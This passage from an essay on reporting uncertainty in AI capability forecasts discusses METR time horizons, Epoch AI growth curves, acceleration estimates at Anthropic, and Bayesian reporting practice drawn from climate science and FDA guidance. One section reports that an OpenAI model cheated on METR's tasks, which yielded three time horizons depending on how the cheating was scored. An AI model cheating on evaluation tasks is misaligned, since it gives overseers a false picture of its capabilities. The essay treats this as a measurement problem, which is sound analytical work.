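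The same difficulty appeared in real data in a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's version 1.1 results. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off fitted the past about equally well, with nearly identical predictive scores, but their forecasts differed widely. With equal weights on the quadratic and the power law, the average date for reaching an 80% time horizon of 125 years is about April 2031. The straight line reaches it roughly 1.7 years later, and the curve that levels off almost never does. A forecaster who gave that last curve substantial weight could not sensibly report an average date.

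Epoch AI judged eight growth curves by how well they predicted later data on four measures of AI capability: its own general index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the early data, measured their errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

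The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Possible reasons are that models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and that the record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

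For each measure, Epoch AI listed the curves that could plausibly be the best instead of averaging the results. It included any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of reruns with a little of the data removed, which it describes as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. The main conclusions were the same under all four ways of preparing the data, but not for all four measures. An average across the measures would show moderate acceleration and hide that one of them shows none.

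The size of an acceleration also depends on what the analyst compares. Epoch AI earlier found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The 40% is a difference between two periods, whereas the two- to threefold difference is between two kinds of AI model.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives two ranges for how much AI progress there has accelerated. The first, 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9, is calculated by comparing how fast Anthropic's benchmark index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. The second, 1.3 to 3, is METR's judgment of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI models on well-specified tasks in general. METR gives no probability for the second range and says only that it would not be surprised by values near either end.

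The ratio depends on which AI models the analyst includes. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only released models, one could argue that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old rate. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies across the methods METR examined by more than the confidence interval.

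The assumed start date of the faster trend matters even more when there are few data after it. In estimates that Anthropic published around the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, growth was 1.86 times the earlier rate if the break came with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it came with Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of one index point changes the estimated growth by about 6 points a year, which is large compared with the earlier rate of under 16 points a year. The midpoint of the two ratios is about 3, but it gives the noisier estimate the same weight as the other.

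METR's judged range is wider than the calculated interval at both ends, and a sceptical prior cannot explain the extra width. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in advance, partly because research tends to have diminishing returns. An assessor could express that view as a normal prior on the log scale, centred on no acceleration with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The calculated interval implies a standard error of about 0.23 doublings, so the data would get nearly five times the weight of the prior. The posterior would be centred on 1.7, with a 95% credible interval of about 1.3 to 2.3. This prior would therefore narrow the interval and lower both ends, whereas METR raised the upper end.

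The judged range instead adds doubts about what the index measures and about the comparison itself. Easily checked tasks may introduce bias, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation of research could speed up progress more. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team. More scores from the same index would not reduce any of these doubts.

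The size of the added doubts is hard to estimate without knowing how much probability the judged range is meant to contain. They account for about 44% of the range's variance on the log scale if it is meant to contain 95% of the probability, and about 76% if it is meant to contain only 80%. Readers also cannot repeat the judgement themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

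The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Both of METR's ranges include values above and below 2, and if the calculated interval were read as a credible interval, the chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold would be roughly even. The policy also requires that AI plausibly caused the acceleration, which the ratio cannot show. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024) that the acceleration may simply reflect the benefits of reasoning models, which Anthropic trained later than OpenAI did. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it.

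Kwa (2026) avoids choosing weights by looking for a conclusion that holds under every statistical assumption considered. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output under several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled output. This lower bound doesn't depend on how plausible each model is, but every model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

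Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. In Cotra's rough calculation, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Squaring doubles the width of the range on a log scale, so a modest disagreement about the software speedup becomes a large one about the labour speedup.

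### Three time horizons for one AI model

In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Averaging the three on the log scale, taking the highest as 270, gives about 60 hours, which doesn't match the result under any of the scoring rules.

Whether to count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it depends on what the time horizon is for. Someone deciding whether to trust the AI model with a job would probably count cheating as failure, because the job did not get done as intended. Someone who wants to know how capable the model is when it doesn't cheat might exclude those attempts. Weights on the three scoring rules would not be probabilities that each rule is correct, since each can be correct for a different question.

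GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons are estimates of different quantities, so more testing would not make them converge, as it would the posteriors in the invented example. If the model kept cheating at the same rate, more attempts would only make each time horizon more precise.

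## What a report should state

METR and Epoch AI publish their variations one at a time and leave readers to judge how much each one matters. Climate scientists, drug regulators and statisticians have more formal methods for showing how much a result depends on a prior, and an AI assessor could borrow from these methods.

### Two ranges for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) estimated it from the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, the historical record and the climates of the distant past. Their baseline Bayesian calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. When they repeated the calculation under other assumptions, including other priors, the 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C.

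The wider range is an envelope, like the assessor's 1.5 to 42 hours. It contains at least 66% of the probability under every tested assumption, and usually more. If the baseline distribution is roughly normal on a log scale, the wider range contains nearly 90% of its probability. A reader who took both ranges for 66% intervals would overestimate the uncertainty, so a report that gives an envelope needs to explain how the analyst built it.

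Publishing both ranges also shows where the result is sensitive to the assumptions. Two-thirds of the robust range's extra width is at the upper end, which matters to anyone planning for severe warming. In a Carbon Brief article, members of the team drew the baseline and robust results as separate bars, thick for the 66% ranges and thin for the 90% ranges.

Robustness tests cover only the alternatives that the analysts consider plausible. According to Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity*, Nic Lewis published a reply that combined the evidence differently. He changed both the statistical method and some of the inputs, and arrived at a much lower estimate.

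Sherwood and colleagues kept the lines of evidence separate, so other researchers can replace one part and rerun the rest, which makes such disputes easier to follow. For example, *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* describes a re-estimate that updates one cloud feedback and leaves the other feedbacks and the historical and ancient evidence unchanged.

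### What the US drug regulator asks for

In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), the US FDA recommends that drug companies specify and justify a trial's prior in the protocol, before they have any results. A prior that borrows from earlier studies needs the most justification. The company should describe every source it used, every source it excluded and why, any evidence against the drug, and how it tried to avoid picking favourable studies.

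The FDA also wants companies to measure the prior's influence. They can report the estimate the prior gives on its own and the prior's effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes. After the trial, the company should check for prior-data conflict and show the results under other reasonable priors, including ones that borrow more or less from earlier studies.

An example in the FDA guidance shows why the prior-only estimate is useful. Suppose a company tests a drug in children and uses the adult results, without discounting them, as its prior. The adult results might meet the usual criteria for success by themselves, and would often outweigh the data from the children's trial. The FDA therefore suggests a prior with a similar centre but a larger spread.

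The drug industry group PhRMA objected that the documentation requirements could discourage companies from using noninformative priors, which contain less information to justify and check (reported by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists). The objection is reasonable for a large trial, where such a prior hardly affects the result, but less convincing when data are scarce, as in the example of 200 trials without a failure. The guidance warns that a noninformative prior can have a large effect when the data provide little information about a quantity.

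The FDA took comments on its guidance on Bayesian methods until March 13, and *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft in June.

### Reporting guidelines in statistics

Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, recommends that researchers in any field explain and justify the prior, simulate data from it to check that it expresses what they meant, and publish their code. An analyst with an informative prior should also show the results from a vague prior or from a range of differently informed ones. For each prior, the report should give a central estimate and a credible interval for every quantity of interest. If the analysis leads to a decision, the report should state whether another prior would change it.

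Researchers often leave out the prior's settings and any sensitivity analysis. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles in which 88% had no sensitivity analysis for the prior and 56% didn't report the numbers that defined the prior. In another review, of 70 epidemiology articles, 66 had no sensitivity analysis.

A table of results under every prior also lets readers check the sensitivity analysis. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* reports such a table for 35 fertility trials. It classifies each trial by its Bayes factor, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods of "some effect" and "no effect". Three normal priors on the effect, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, gave the same classification in all 35 trials. A fourth prior with heavier tails changed the classification of three borderline trials, but none moved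 from supporting one hypothesis to supporting the other.

The numbers in the table are odd. For the first trial, the Bayes factors under the three normal priors are 0.2329, 0.2335 and 0.2337. The marginal likelihood penalises vague priors, so for a roughly normal estimate, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 should cut a Bayes factor like this to little more than a quarter of its value. Unless the Bayes factors were calculated in some unusual way, the check may not have worked as intended. All four priors are also centred on zero, and Kruschke notes that varying only the width of such a prior may miss the priors that someone would form from earlier findings.

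### Displaying every analysis

Some researchers go further and use multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016. The analyst lists the reasonable options at each step, such as which participants to exclude and how to group them, then runs every combination and shows all the results. METR's eleven alternative ways of fitting its time horizons are a small example.

A specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in a 2020 paper, can display such results. It plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one beneath it. If all the high estimates share one choice, the reader can see which choice to question. Simonsohn and colleagues also rerun the analyses on shuffled data to test whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance if there were no effect. A time horizon has no "no effect" value, so only the display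 applies to the invented example.

Suppose the assessor uses the expanded grid, which combines the prior centres of 2, 8 and 32 hours with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The table sorts the six settings by the chance that the new AI model's time horizon exceeds 16 hours, as in a specification curve.

| Prior centre | Prior standard deviation | Chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
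| 2 hours | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 6% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 8% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 13% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 25% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 50% |

The display shows that widening the prior raises the chance when the centre is at 2 or 8 hours and lowers it when the centre is at 32 hours. An average would not show this.

The common objection to reporting a count of settings is that readers will treat it as a probability. In this table, half of the settings give a chance above 10%. In the original grid, which had only the settings with a standard deviation of 1, a third of them did. The share rose because the assessor added settings, not because she ran more tests or changed her mind about the AI model. Someone who reports that "half of all analyses" support a conclusion weights every setting equally, usually without defending that choice.

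The display also can't include every prior setting. Kruschke's worked example, a comparison of star ratings for two films, has a prior with 27 adjustable numbers. Trying every combination of three values for each would take more than seven trillion analyses. Kruschke recommends choosing changes that matter for the theory in question or that would answer a reasonable sceptic. A specification curve therefore depends on the analyst's choice of settings as much as an average does, but readers can see which settings she chose.

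### A sample report

The assessor can put what readers need in a short table. She fixes the prior settings and their starting weights before the tests and gives a reason for each setting, so that readers who disagree can reject that setting.

| Analysis | Basis | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | No prior | 8 hours | 2 to 31 hours |
| Low setting | The AI model is a minor refresh | 4 hours | 1.5 to 10 hours |
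| Middle setting | Last year's trend continues | 8 hours | 3 to 21 hours |
| High setting | The AI model had a much larger training run | 16 hours | 6 to 42 hours |
| Pooled | Linear pool with starting weights of one third, updated to 21%, 58% and 21% | 8 hours | 2.2 to 29 hours |

Below the table, she would add some notes:

- The first interval is a confidence interval and the others are credible intervals.
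- Each prior counts for as much as the whole test suite.
- Differences between the prior settings account for 46% of the pooled variance. This share depends on how far apart the settings are.
- With fixed weights of one third, the pooled interval would be 2 to 33 hours and the share 57%.

For a policymaker, she could write:

> "We estimate that the AI model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, but the true task length could be from 2 to 29 hours, partly because we ran too few tests to tell which assumptions about its training to use."

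The sentence leaves out the 46% because few people think in variances, but readers can still see from it that assumptions contribute to the range. It also doesn't imply that the AI model can work alone for 8 hours.

The first row is the most useful for readers who hold a different prior. A reader who expected a time horizon of 16 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling, can combine that belief with the tests' estimate of 8 hours, which has a standard error of one doubling, to get about 11 hours. They couldn't do this with the pooled interval because it already includes three priors they don't hold.

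The assessor could instead follow the climate example, publishing the middle setting's 3 to 21 hours as the baseline and the envelope of 1.5 to 42 hours as the wider range. That format suits an analyst who has one preferred prior and wants to show how much the answer could change under other priors. It would mislead readers if she thinks the high setting is nearly as plausible as the middle one, because they will probably treat the baseline as her real answer.

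### Reporting against a threshold

An interval may not be the right thing to report when someone has to make a decision. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any AI model whose 50% time horizon is likely enough to exceed 16 hours. The FDA's guidance describes a similar rule for judging whether a drug works:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The regulator would use the time horizon for d and 16 hours for a. She also has to choose c, which needs to be much lower for requiring safeguards than for approving a drug, because she wants to act well before she is sure.

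On the assessor's scale, 16 hours is x = 4. The posterior means are 2, 3 and 4 under the low, middle and high settings, each with a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71. The threshold is therefore 2.83 standard deviations above the low mean, 1.41 above the middle mean and equal to the high mean. The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those from each prior before the tests.

| Prior setting | Chance of exceeding 16 hours before the tests | After the tests |
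|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 16% | 8% |
| High | 84% | 50% |
| Equal average | 33% | 19% |

The left-hand column follows the FDA's suggestion to report what the prior implies by itself. Under the high setting, the assessor was 84% sure, before seeing the test results, that the AI model would cross the threshold. The results lowered that probability, but not below one half.

The average of 19% is a reasonable betting probability for someone who gives each setting a final weight of one third. But as in the dispute over seismic hazard, the average doesn't show how much the results differ between settings. None of the settings gives a chance near 19%, and the high setting accounts for 86% of the average.

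The settings differ enough to change the decision. If the regulator sets c at 10%, the average and the high setting require safeguards, but the low and middle settings don't. At 5%, the middle setting requires them too. At 25%, only the high setting does. The regulator should therefore choose c before seeing the results, because anyone who knew the average was 19% could secure safeguards by proposing 15% or avoid them by proposing 20%.

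Kruschke recommends that researchers who compare hypotheses report the prior probability a reader would need in order to reach the decision threshold. With a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a hypothesis, for example, a reader needs a prior probability of at least 65.5% to end up 95% sure of it. The assessor can likewise report how much starting weight the high setting needs for the pooled chance to exceed 10%. If the low and middle settings share the remaining weight equally and she updates all the weights on the test results, the high setting needs a starting weight above about 16%. The regulator can then judge the result without accepting the assessor's weights, by deciding whether there was at least a one-in-six chance, before the tests, that the high setting was the right one.

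The regulator may also be able to find out whether the high setting is right. It rests on news of a much larger training run, which the developer could confirm or deny. If the developer confirms it, the estimate is the high setting's 50%, and if the developer denies it, the estimate is 4%, the equal average of the other two settings. The answer would therefore decide whether the AI model needs safeguards under a 10% rule. A regulator who saw only the 19% average of all three settings would have no reason to suspect this.

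### Whether several intervals confuse readers

Some may object that most readers want one answer. Even experienced researchers misread single confidence intervals, and a table of five gives them more to misread. A range of probabilities is even harder to understand, because it adds uncertainty about a number that already expresses uncertainty. If a report gives the chance as "between 0.2% and 50%", a company might quote the first figure and its critics the second.

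Some research on public trust suggests that readers can handle a range. Van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, and that vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Their experiments, including one on the BBC News website, tested one range around one number, so they don't show how people would read three intervals from three priors, or whether people would understand why the intervals differ.

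The critics are right that a press release or a summary for ministers should have one interval and one sentence. The table should go directly underneath for readers who need it, because without it they would have no way to object to the assessor's weights.

She can also test the report on a few policymakers before publishing it. She could ask how long the AI model can work unsupervised, whether more testing would narrow the range, and what they would want to know before deciding on safeguards. If they answer "8 hours" to the first question, she should rewrite the sentence. If nobody asks about the training run, she should move the reasons for the three settings closer to the top.
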